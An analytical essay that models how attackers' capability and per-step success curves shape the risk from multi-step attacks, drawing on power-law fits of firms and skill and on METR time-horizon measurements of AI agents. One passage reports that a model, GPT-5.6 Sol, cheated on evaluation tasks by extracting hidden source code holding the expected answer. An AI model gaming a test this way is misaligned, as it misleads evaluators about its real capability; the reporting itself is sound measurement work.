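| Step curve | 3 steps: successes per million actors | 3 steps: median capability of a perpetrator | 10 steps: successes per trillion actors | 10 steps: median capability of a perpetrator |
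|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 3.5 | 3.4 | 79 | 24,000 |
| Cumulative bell curve | 0.4 | 45 | 81 | 25,000 |
| Logistic with a 1% floor | 14 | 1.9 | 86 | 22,000 |
| Logistic with a 10% floor | 1,400 | 1.5 | 550 | 4 |

With ten steps, the choice between the logistic and the bell curve hardly matters, because perpetrators' capability is around or above the difficulty of the steps, where the two curves nearly agree. With three steps, replacing the logistic with the bell curve cuts successes to an eighth and makes the median perpetrator 13 times as capable, because shorter chains depend more on the low end of the curve, about which least is known.

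The difficulty rule explains why the bell curve shifts the answer towards stronger actors. The curve's lower end falls faster than any power of x, so the weakest actors always stop accounting for the most successes once the difficulty is high enough, even in a one-step chain. A floor has the opposite effect, because it keeps the number of successes per actor at or above cᴺ however hard the steps become. As the difficulty increases without limit, the perpetrators approach a random sample of the population.

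A 10% floor overturns the ten-step result. The median perpetrator's capability falls from 24,000 to 4, because one in 10 billion weak actors gets lucky ten times in a row, and actors strong enough to succeed by ability are even rarer. However, a modest floor at every step seems much harder to justify than a large one at a single step. Guessing on a multiple-choice test works the same way for every question, but an attacker's luck is more likely to apply at one particular step, such as when someone hands over finished work. The other nine steps would then still stop nearly all the weak actors. A small floor also has little effect on a long chain, as the 1% row shows.

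*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports a similar dependence on near-zero success rates when a language model gets many attempts at each problem in a set. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails drops exponentially with the number of attempts, but the failure measure for the whole set (minus the logarithm of the average success rate) may drop only as a power law. The paper proves that this happens if and only if the density of single-attempt success rates follows a power law near zero. The pattern therefore depends on the problems the model almost never solves, and measurements on problems it solves a third of the time would not reveal it. The attack model adds up over actors and steps instead of problems and attempts, but when chains are short, its results also depend on near-zero success rates that measurements at higher rates would not reveal.

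### One step harder than the rest

The earlier example in which only the hardest step mattered used the curve that gets steeper on a log scale as difficulty rises.

With the log-scale curve, steepness and difficulty are separate choices. Suppose a = 1, four steps have a difficulty of 10, and a fifth has a difficulty of 10,000.

| | Steep steps (k = 2) | Gentle steps (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Successes per 1,000 actors | 0.16 | 1.7 |
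| Median capability of a perpetrator | 10,000 | 98 |
| Removing the hard step multiplies successes by | about 310 | 17 |
| Removing the four easier steps multiplies successes by | almost exactly 1 | 11 |

If the chance of success at each step rises steeply with capability, the old conclusion holds and the easier steps add almost no protection. If it rises gradually, the median perpetrator has a hundredth of the capability that the hard step supposedly requires, and succeeded at it despite having only a 9% chance. The four easier steps together then provide almost as much protection as the hard one.

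For actors with capabilities between 10 and 10,000, only the hard step still separates strong from weak. Their chance of passing it grows roughly as xᵏ, while their number falls as x⁻ᵃ. Perpetrators are concentrated near the hardest step's difficulty if k is greater than a, and at lower capabilities if k is smaller. Montague argued that weak actors pose no threat because one step is enormously difficult. In this model, that conclusion also requires the step to be steep, so that an actor with a hundredth of the required resources has practically no chance of passing it, rather than a 9% chance. His argument that nobody can work out the answer without large tests bears on his conclusion more directly than his estimate of the step's difficulty, because it is a reason to think the step is steep.

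The next table collects the largest effects.

| Assumption | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness (one step, x₀ = 10) | g from 0.1 to 0.5 | strong actors' share of successes rises from 32% to 91% |
| Chain length (r = 4) | 3 steps to 10 | median perpetrator's capability rises from 3.4 to 24,000 |
| Difficulty (a = 2, k = 0.5) | halved at every step | successes multiply by 2.7 with 3 steps, by 4 with 6 or 10 |
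| Capability tail (threshold of 1,000) | power law (a = 1) to lognormal with log-spread 1 | halving the threshold multiplies the number of able actors by 100 instead of 2, but from almost zero |
| Lower end of the curve (10 steps) | no floor to a 10% floor | median perpetrator's capability falls from 24,000 to 4 |
| One very hard step (a = 1) | k from 2 to 0.5 | median perpetrator's capability falls from 10,000 to 98 |

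### Why neither curve means anything without the other

All these comparisons treat the capability distribution and the step curve as separate assumptions. But capability has no natural unit, so a modeller can measure it on a different scale, which changes both curves at once.

Let y be the natural logarithm of x. If x follows a power law with tail exponent a, then y follows an exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed. The step curve becomes an ordinary logistic in y, with slope k and its midpoint at ln d. Each actor's chance of success, the number of successes and the ranking of the perpetrators stay the same. Two modellers could therefore disagree about whether a few actors are far more capable than the rest, yet predict exactly the same outcomes.

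Yinqiu He sets out the general version for tests, where the chance that a randomly chosen person answers a given set of questions correctly has the same formula as the chance of completing an attack chain. Any increasing transformation of ability changes the density of ability and the question curves but leaves the predicted answers the same. Yinqiu He therefore takes ability to be uniform between 0 and 1 in the proofs, which is possible for any continuous distribution.

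The same move in the attack model replaces capability with rank. Let u be the share of actors who are more capable than a given actor. That actor's chance of passing a step is then

s = 1 / (1 + (d/m)ᵏ u¹ᐟʳ)

The tail exponent a no longer appears on its own, leaving r and (d/m)ᵏ, the odds that the weakest actor fails a step. A model with a = 2, k = 0.5 and a difficulty of 10,000 is therefore the same as one with a = 4, k = 1 and a difficulty of 100, although the first tail looks much heavier. An estimate of the tail exponent alone does not show whether weak or strong actors are the likely perpetrators.

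A modeller can avoid part of the problem by assuming a particular step curve. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025), a paper on ranking countries by test results, shows that if the question curves are logistic, only linear changes to the ability scale leave the predicted answers unchanged. In an attack model, the modeller can likewise only shift or stretch log capability without changing the predictions. Stretching changes a and k together but does not change r, so the value of r is a real claim about the world if the curve really is logistic.

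Test designers can check that condition. He proves that, with the distribution of ability fixed, the answers determine the question curves more and more precisely as the number of questions grows without limit. But an attack chain may have only five steps, and an actor who fails the second never attempts the third. If the steps are equally difficult and s is an actor's chance of passing each one, even a perfect record of where every actor stopped would give only the population averages of s, s², s³, s⁴ and s⁵. Many different distributions of s have the same five averages.

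The other way to avoid this problem is to tie capability to something measurable, such as money or staff. The distribution then becomes an empirical question, and the step curve becomes a claim about how much more often an actor with twice the money succeeds. Comparing lognormal and power-law capability requires a scale of this kind, because the effect of "halving the difficulty" depends on the units. For example, suppose capability is lognormal with a log-spread of 1, and we re-measure it so that it follows a power law with a = 1. A tool that halves a threshold of 1,000 on the old scale cuts it about a hundredfold on the new one. A tail exponent estimated from wealth data should therefore be used only with a step curve that is also a function of wealth.

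## What is known about the spread of money, organisation and skill

Researchers can count money, staff and what skilled people produce, so they can check the shape of the capability distribution on those scales against data. The distributions appear to have heavy tails in nearly every case, but a power law fits better than other heavy-tailed curves much less often. Very little of the data comes from people who want to do harm.

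### Fitting a power law

If x follows a power law, the share of a population above x falls along a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the slope gives the exponent. Researchers have plotted data this way and drawn a line through the points since the economist Vilfredo Pareto studied wealth at the end of the 19th century. Clauset and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 artificial values from a power law with a = 1.5. A least-squares line through a histogram gave 0.39 when the bins had equal widths and 0.19 when they widened with x. The standard errors were 0.05 and 0.02, far smaller than the actual errors. About 3 actors in 100,000 exceed 1,000 times the minimum if a = 1.5, compared with nearly 7 in 100 if a = 0.39.

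Other distributions also produce lines that look straight on logarithmic axes. For a lognormal, the slope of the density steepens by ln 10 / σ² for each tenfold rise in x, where σ is the standard deviation of ln x. With σ = 2, the slope changes by only 0.58, and the scatter of the points can hide the bend if the data cover just one or two powers of ten. A straight line may then explain almost all the variance even though the power law is wrong.

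Clauset and colleagues propose a procedure with four steps.

1. Choose the cut-off m above which the power law is supposed to hold. Try each possible value, fit a power law to the data above it, and measure the largest gap between the fitted cumulative curve and the observed one (the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance). Keep the cut-off with the smallest gap. A cut-off that is too low lets in data that do not follow a power law, and one that is too high throws away good data.
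2. Estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood, which means picking the value that makes the observed data most probable. For n values above the cut-off, the answer is a = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/m), the reciprocal of the average log ratio to the cut-off.
3. Test the fit. Generate a few thousand artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fit each of them afresh, and find the share p whose gap is larger than the gap in the real data. Reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less.
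4. Compare the power law with the lognormal and other candidates by the ratio of their likelihoods, and check whether chance alone could have decided which one came out ahead. If it could, the data favour neither.

A power law can fit a data set adequately and still fit no better than a lognormal. Clauset and colleagues tested 24 data sets that people had thought might follow power laws, and found an adequate fit in 17. The power law clearly beat every alternative only for the word frequencies in *Moby Dick*. City populations and the intensity of wars could plausibly follow either a power law or a lognormal. They conclude that telling the two apart generally takes an extremely large data set. In one deliberately hard test, they needed about 1,000 values above the cut-off where the power law begins just to locate that cut-off reliably.

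Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2012), in *A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions*, point out that the procedure can reject data simulated from a true power law, and they propose a simpler rule for the cut-off. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) makes the same criticism and adds that there is no reason to expect the smallest gap to mark a meaningful cut-off. A low p-value at the third step is therefore weaker evidence against a power law than it appears.

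### Wealth and firms

The study of power laws began with wealth, but a power law does not fit the wealth data that Clauset and colleagues tested. For the 400 richest Americans in October 2003, they estimated a tail exponent of 1.3 from the 302 people above a cut-off of $900 million, but the goodness-of-fit test rejected the power law (p = 0.00). The lognormal did no better and the exponential did much worse, so the tail is heavy, but none of the standard distributions describes it well. These figures also cover only the extremely rich, whereas most of the lone attackers and small groups in a risk model would have between a few thousand and a few million dollars.

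Firms are a better stand-in for organisations. Axtell (2001), in *Zipf distribution of US firm sizes*, found that the probability of a firm being larger than s is inversely proportional to s, which is a power law whose exponent, a, is close to 1. The data were 1997 census records on about 5.5 million companies, according to Science News, with size measured in employees.

In *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions*, Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2018) returned to the Census Bureau's database, repeated Axtell's procedure and got almost the same exponent, 1.057 against his 1.059. When they used maximum likelihood on the full set of firms for 1997, they got 0.61, and a lognormal fitted better than any power law. Axtell had sorted the firms into 13 bins whose widths grew in powers of three and run a regression through the 13 points, which gives a few giant firms as much weight as millions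 of small ones.

Kondo and colleagues also fitted both curves to the upper tail alone, with different cut-offs.

| Firms with at least | Number of firms | Power-law tail exponent | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 employees | 3,750,000 | 0.76 | lognormal |
| 10 | 1,160,000 | 1.05 | lognormal |
| 50 | 210,000 | 1.12 | power law |
| 200 | 43,000 | 1.05 | power law |
| 300 | 28,000 | 1.02 | neither |
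| 1,000 | 8,100 | 1.01 | lognormal |
| 10,000 | 800 | 1.23 | lognormal |

The exponent for firm sizes rises, falls back and rises again as the cut-off changes, whereas it would stay the same if firm sizes followed a power law. The power law fits better only in a band in the middle.

For a risk model, the size of the difference between the two curves matters more than which one fits better. The lognormal fitted to firms with at least 1,000 employees has a log-spread of 3.73, which is wide enough to make it behave much like a power law. In a new calculation from the fitted values, 1.0% of those firms would have more than 100,000 employees under the power law and 0.6% under the lognormal. The two shares differ by a factor of ten only at 10 million employees, more than any firm has.

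Curves fitted to the whole population do far worse at the top. In 1997, firms with at least 10,000 employees accounted for 25% of employment. When Kondo and colleagues simulated firms from curves fitted to all firms, the power law put 99.9% of employment in firms of that size. The lognormal put only 0.2% there, although it matched the numbers of small and medium-sized firms well. A modeller who fits a capability curve to ordinary people and then uses it to estimate the capability of the strongest actors could make the same kind of error.

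### States and violent groups

States are the strongest actors in these models, and only about 200 exist. Even a complete and accurate list of military budgets or national output would leave perhaps a hundred values above a cut-off, too few for the test to distinguish a power law even from an exponential. But a modeller hardly needs a curve for states, because the model can use the actual list directly.

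For violent groups, the closest evidence comes from *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009), a statistical study of nearly 400 groups from 1968 to 2008. It treats a group as a factory that produces political violence and reinvests the proceeds in more capacity. Larger groups attacked more often, but the study found no evidence that the severity of an attack depended on a group's size or experience. Religiously motivated groups grew fastest.

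If the number of attempts a group makes is proportional to its size, the tail exponent is one lower for attempts than for groups. For example, an exponent of 2 among groups becomes 1 among attempts. In that case, only one group in 10,000 is more than 100 times the minimum size, but these groups make 1% of all attempts.

The finding about severity is harder to apply to a long chain of difficult steps, where an organisation's size might be a much greater advantage. Most terrorist attacks are fairly simple, and a small cell may be able to carry them out as well as a large organisation can.

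### Skill

Skill has no unit, so researchers usually measure what people produce. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) challenged personnel psychologists' usual assumption that job performance follows a bell curve. They compared the normal distribution with a power law in 198 samples, covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and concluded that performance follows a power law. In their first study, they counted the articles that 490,185 researchers in 54 fields had published in the top five journals of their field over nine and a half years. The power law fitted better in every field, with an average chi-square misfit of about 24,000, compared with 44 trillion for the normal distribution.

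The chi-square of 44 trillion is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because chi-square divides each squared discrepancy by the number of people the curve predicts. One prolific author in a range where the normal distribution predicts a ten-trillionth of a person adds ten trillion to the total. The comparison still shows that the normal distribution fits publication counts very badly. But O'Boyle and Aguinis did not test the lognormal, which would also have fit much better than the normal, so their result is evidence for a heavy tail but not for a power law in particular.

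Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the extreme skew might come from the measures. They list seven criteria a measure must meet before anyone can infer the distribution of performance from it. The first two are that it reflect behaviour and that it combine many behaviours. Publication in a top journal depends partly on editors, and votes and award nominations, which O'Boyle and Aguinis also used, depend even more on other people's choices.

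Output can also have a heavier tail than ability. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) gives the example of citations, which could go mostly to one paper simply because everyone cites whatever is already cited most. Book sales are similar, since a writer can sell the same book any number of times and successful writers gain fans who buy the next one. Someone slightly better than average at raising money in secret or avoiding the police gets no such boost, so the spread of book sales or citations is probably a poor guide to the spread of skill at one step of an attack.

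### Why multiplying factors gives a lognormal

A chain of steps is a simpler way to get large differences in output from modest differences in ability. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, found that some scientists publish at least fifty times as fast as others, a far bigger difference than in how fast people run a mile or speak. He suggested that a scientist has to clear a series of hurdles to publish a paper. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a blog post about the article, lists eight: thinking of a good problem, being able to work on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write up, writing adequately, profiting from criticism, submitting the paper, and persisting with the changes a journal asks for. In this model, output is proportional to the product of the chances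 of clearing each hurdle, so somebody who is 50% better at all eight produces about 26 (1.5⁸) times as much.

If output is the product of many independent factors, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. By the central limit theorem, that sum is roughly normally distributed whatever the distributions of the individual factors, as long as no single term dominates. Output is therefore roughly lognormal.

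When independent factors multiply, the variances of their logarithms add. Suppose eight independent factors are each lognormal with a log-spread of 0.5. One person in 1,000 is then about 5 times as good as the median at any one factor. The product of all eight has a log-spread of 0.5 × √8 = 1.4, so one person in 1,000 produces about 80 times as much as the median. If the same people are good at everything, the spread is much wider, because the eight log-spreads add directly, to 4. The attack models assume this when they use a single capability for every step.

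Eight factors may still be too few for the lognormal to hold in the tail, particularly since a chance of success cannot exceed 1. Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, assumed that each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and a maximum. Each factor then averages half its maximum, so with n factors the highest possible output is 2ⁿ times the average. Three factors fitted Shockley's data well. At the Los Alamos laboratory, for example, 161 men had produced 258 publications, an average of 1.6 each, so the model's maximum is about 13 per man. Three was also the number of qualities that Zener had for years told students research requires: curiosity, ability to learn and intellectual vigour.

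With many factors, Zener's curve approaches a lognormal, but with three it also reproduces the ways Shockley's data departed from a lognormal. The same publication records are therefore consistent with both a lognormal, which has no upper limit, and a curve that stops at eight times the average. If a step needs someone fifty times as productive as the average, a few people would qualify under the lognormal but none under Zener's three-factor curve.

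Readers commenting on the blog post suggest instead that early success brings money and attention, which bring more success. If so, the tail reflects differences in resources more than differences in skill. This kind of growth can produce either a lognormal or a power law. Sizes that grow and shrink by random percentages become lognormal, but if they also tend to drift downwards and cannot fall below a floor, they settle into a power law.

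### Combining money and skill

The tail of capability depends on how money, staff, equipment and skill combine. If they multiply and are independent, the heaviest tail among them determines the tail of the product, by Breiman's lemma. Firms seem to fit this pattern roughly. Kondo and colleagues find that the productivity of manufacturing plants is closer to a lognormal than to a power law. For firm size, the product of a lognormal and a power law with an exponent of about 1.25 fits actual employment shares much better than either distribution alone. If attackers resemble firms, the most capable stand out mainly through money and organisation, because differences in skill are too small to produce the extreme values.

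The result reverses if an actor is only as strong as its scarcest resource. Suppose two independent resources each follow a power law with a = 1, so that for each resource, 1% of actors have more than 100 times the minimum. If capability is the product of the two, 5.6% of actors exceed 100 times the minimum capability. If it is the smaller of the two, only 0.01% do. A rich group with no trained staff counts as strong under the first rule and weak under the second. Rich groups can often hire skilled people, which favours the first rule, but a group that must stay secret cannot advertise for specialists.

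### From all actors to those who would try

Apart from the data on terrorist groups, all these data describe people and organisations in general. A risk model needs data on the capability of actors who would attempt a given attack, and willingness to attempt it may vary with capability.

Suppose the chance that an actor tries is proportional to x⁻ᶜ, where x is the actor's capability and c is positive if stronger actors are less willing. If capability follows a power law with tail exponent a among all actors, it follows one with exponent a + c among those who try. With a = 1 and c = 1, the share of actors above 1,000 times the minimum capability falls from one in 1,000 to one in a million. A lognormal keeps its log-spread σ, but its median falls by a factor of exp(cσ²). With c = 1 and the log-spread of 1.74 that Kondo and colleagues estimate for all firms in 1997, the median actor who tries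 is about a twentieth as capable as the median of all actors.

If the power law is right, a few hundred observations are enough to estimate *a* to within about 0.1. *c* is far less certain, and even its sign is unclear. States have a lot to lose and talented scientists usually have better options, which suggests a positive *c*. But the larger terrorist groups attacked more often, which suggests a negative *c*, at least among actors already committed to violence. Willingness might also peak in the middle of the capability range, as Montague's argument about sects implies, in which case no single exponent describes the actors who try.

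A list of known plotters that included those who failed would help, but it would have its own bias, because actors who fail at the very first step mostly go unrecorded. Well below the difficulty of that step, the chance of passing it grows as xᵏ, so known plotters have an apparent tail exponent of a + c − k. If c and k are both 1, the two effects cancel, and known plotters in that range would look like a random sample of the whole population, even though an actor with ten times the capability is only a tenth as likely to try.

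## Measured success curves: AI agents on long tasks

Researchers have fitted a step curve to data for AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and take many actions in a row. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, gives agents software tasks, times skilled people on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the agents' successes and failures. Each agent makes about a thousand attempts, far more than anyone will ever record for rare attacks. Researchers know the middle of the curve fairly well, but not the ends.

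### How METR fits the curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The shortest include picking the shell script out of four file names, which takes a person three seconds, and the longest take 30 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it, or an expert's estimate where there were no usable times. Each agent tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure.

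The fitted chance that an agent completes a task of length t is

p = hᵏ / (hᵏ + tᵏ)

METR estimates h and k separately for each agent. The agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, its 50% time horizon. The formula is the log-scale step curve, with the horizon as the agent's capability and the human time as the difficulty. The 80% horizon is h / 4¹ᐟᵏ, so the steeper the curve, the closer together the two horizons are. (A horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people.)

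The agents in the 2025 paper had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which implies a steepness between about 0.8 and 1. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released later that year, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the same suite. Its steepness is therefore 0.58, and doubling the horizon would multiply the odds of success by 1.5, compared with 2 at a steepness of 1.

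This difference is large over a chain of steps. An actor with a hundredth of the capability a step requires passes it 6% of the time if k is 0.58 and 1% of the time if k is 1. Over four such steps, the chances of success differ by a factor of about 1,700. A modeller could use either value for attackers only if the capability distribution uses the same human-time scale.

### What the horizon depends on

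In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1*). Only five of those 31 have lengths based on people's measured times. The estimated 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320, and its 95% interval narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729. Estimates for some other models changed proportionally more. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

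METR then found a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had included a penalty on steep slopes that made every curve slightly too shallow (METR 2026, a March post by Alexander Barry on modelling assumptions). Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons. The 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 predates the correction, so it is probably somewhat low.

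Barry also tried other defensible choices. The table shows their effect on the results for Claude Opus 4.6. That model had the longest horizon at the time, so it had the fewest tasks beyond its reach from which to estimate its curve. The figure for a shared steepness is calculated from his results.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard logistic, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
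| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| One steepness shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Unpublished tasks only, adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, a better record on short tasks surprisingly lowers the 50% horizon by a quarter. This happens because the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on short tasks, so an occasional blunder there counts heavily against the fit. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure on a task with a predicted rate of 50%. The fit compensates by flattening the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When Barry removed those blunders, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over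 two hours. A low measured steepness may therefore partly reflect carelessness on trivial tasks rather than how success falls off on hard ones.

Errors in the task lengths have a similar effect. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. He is least sure of his adjustment for these errors. He regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Nearly all his alternative estimates fall within the intervals METR already publishes.

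Barry's predictions for groups of tasks he had left out of the fit were better when all AI models shared one steepness than when each had its own. This supports a common assumption in attack models, that every actor's curve has the same steepness.

How attempts are scored can matter more than any of the factors above. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. If METR counts attempts with cheating as failures, as it usually does, the 50% horizon is about 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). If it discards them, the horizon is 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). If it counts them as successes, the horizon is over 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these measurements robust.

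Anyone building an attack model has to make the same choice about what counts as passing a step. Shortcuts should not all be counted as failures or all as successes. An attacker who gets round a step has passed it, but a shortcut that exploits the way a test is scored may have no equivalent outside the test.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's fit assumes that a task's difficulty for an agent rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used a version of Rasch's model that estimates each task's difficulty from the agents' results and allows a nonlinear relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time.

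Difficulty hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, but rises in nearly a straight line elsewhere. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both have improved tenfold on METR's scale. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures, mainly because of models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. The line may not continue for tasks longer than those in the suite, and METR labels horizons above 16 hours unreliable.

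Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found the same difficulty with trends over time. Four growth curves fitted the existing horizons equally well. Under one, horizons reach 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033, and under another, between July 2028 and March 2032. In METR (2026), a January note on the limits of time horizons, one of the original paper's main authors also warns that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

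METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but agents do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the designs useful.

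In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that agents manage much shorter tasks in real work than METR's trend implies. This is a reason for caution in applying the trend to attacks too, since their steps are rarely self-contained, automatically scored exercises. But Naam's comparison also changes the kind of task and how success is judged, so the gap doesn't measure the logistic curve's error.

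### A constant chance of failure per minute

The logistic curve describes how success falls with task length but does not explain why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a mechanism. Suppose a long task is a sequence of small subtasks, all of which must succeed, and the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work. Success then halves with every additional h minutes:

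p = 2⁻ᵗᐟʰ

The constant-hazard model is pᴺ, the chain of equal and independent steps, with minutes in place of steps. It has one parameter per agent, where the logistic has two. It predicts that the 80% horizon is always 0.322 times the 50% horizon, because ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at that time, the measured ratio was about a quarter, which is close enough given the noise. For Claude Opus 4.5, constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but the estimate was 27 minutes.

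Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool in the study of survival times, which adds a shape parameter κ:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

A κ of 1 gives Ord's constant hazard. If κ is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave up the constant rate, mainly because every model departed from it in the same direction.

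Hamilton's curve and METR's logistic fit about equally well, with each fitting better for seven of 14 language models. The next table applies the candidate curves to the old figures for Claude Opus 4.5. The last column is for a task ten times as long as the model's 50% horizon, where the agent is comparable to a weak actor facing a hard step.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 48-hour task |
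|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, from the 50% point | 93 min | 4 min | 0.1% |
| Weibull with κ = 0.6, from the 50% point | 44 min | 15 s | 6% |
| Weibull through both points (κ = 0.48) | 27 min | 2.5 s | 12% |
| Logistic through both points | 27 min | 7 s | 21% |

All four curves agree at 289 minutes. At 99% reliability, constant hazard gives a horizon nearly 40 times as long as the logistic's, but on the long task the logistic gives a chance of success about 200 times as high as constant hazard does. Even the two curves that pass through both measured points give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of nearly three. The gap is wider in the fits to METR's full data, where Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's. He slightly prefers the Weibull as the more plausible mechanism but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

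More data could in principle determine the shape of the success curve for very short tasks. METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing between failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. The suite has no tasks over 30 hours, so a 48-hour task is beyond the data for any agent. Results for weaker agents can show how success declines on tasks far longer than their horizons, but applying those results to a stronger agent assumes that the curve keeps its shape.

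The curve for people does reach further past its 50% point. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and at more than 20% of those that took 12. A constant hazard would give 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's 2025 paper puts it at 6.25%, which is the correct figure for six hours.)

### Half the attempts or half the tasks

A hazard that falls with time could mean that agents settle into a task or learn to correct their mistakes, which is roughly how Hamilton reads it. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the hazard within each task were constant.

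Suppose an agent's half-life is 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. It then completes 45% of four-hour tasks. A single constant hazard fitted to that result predicts 4% success on 16-hour tasks, but the true rate is 25%, with nearly all the successes on the easier tasks. The hazard appears to fall over time because the agent has already failed most of the harder tasks. The early steps of an attack chain filter out less capable actors in the same way.

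Good evidence shows that tasks of equal length differ a great deal in how hard they are for AI agents. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes GPT-5's performance on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range around its 50% horizon at the time. GPT-5 always solved about a third of these tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across the whole data set, Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's attempts at a given task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. This would happen about 60% of the time if the attempts were independent and each succeeded with the probability given by the fitted curve.

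On GPT-5's figures, repeated attempts produce a success on only about two thirds of tasks at the 50% horizon length. If every attempt at these tasks had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would produce at least one success on 98% of them. A 50% horizon therefore does not mean that each task of that length has a 50% chance of success.

In the dose-response picture, much of the variation in a step's tolerance is between tasks, and less is between attempts at the same task. An attack model that takes a success rate from many different tasks and treats each attempt as an independent draw would therefore overstate what an actor gains by trying again. It would also understate how often a successful actor could repeat the same attack. In the earlier ten-step chain with r = 4, only 3% of perpetrators would succeed a second time, but that calculation assumed an independent draw at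 every step. If real steps behave like METR's tasks, more perpetrators would succeed again on the same chain, though not necessarily on a different one.

### A chain of 32 steps

METR scores each task as a whole, so Ord had to infer the subtasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a simulated network exercise with 32 explicit steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and had not finished the exercise.

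Suppose the agent passes every step with the same chance p, independently, and stops at its first failure. The average number of steps completed is

p + p² + p³ + … + p³²

which equals 16 when p is about 95.3%. An agent that reliable would complete all 32 steps in about 22% of runs. The missing finish therefore looks like evidence against equal steps, but its weight depends on the number of runs. With a 22% chance each time, five runs would all fall short 30% of the time, and ten runs 9% of the time. It would take 13 runs without a finish to bring the figure below 5%.

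The average is also uncertain when there are few runs. If all steps are equally hard, the number completed per run has a standard deviation of about 11, so an average of 16 from ten runs would have a standard error of 3.6 steps. If the true average were one standard error lower, each run would have an 11% chance of finishing, and all ten would fail to finish about a third of the time.

The interpretation depends even more on what the average counts. If an agent can skip a failed step and attempt the others, completing an average of 16 of 32 steps means a 50% chance per step, and the chance of completing all 32 is about one in four billion. If a run can end because the agent reaches a limit on time or computing, some of the stops are not failures, and a higher limit could change the result without any change in skill.

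An average of 16 steps completed can come from very different patterns of success, even when an agent must pass the steps in order. An agent that always passes the first 16 steps and always fails the 17th has this average and never finishes the task. An agent that fails the first step half the time but otherwise passes every step has the same average and finishes in half of its runs.

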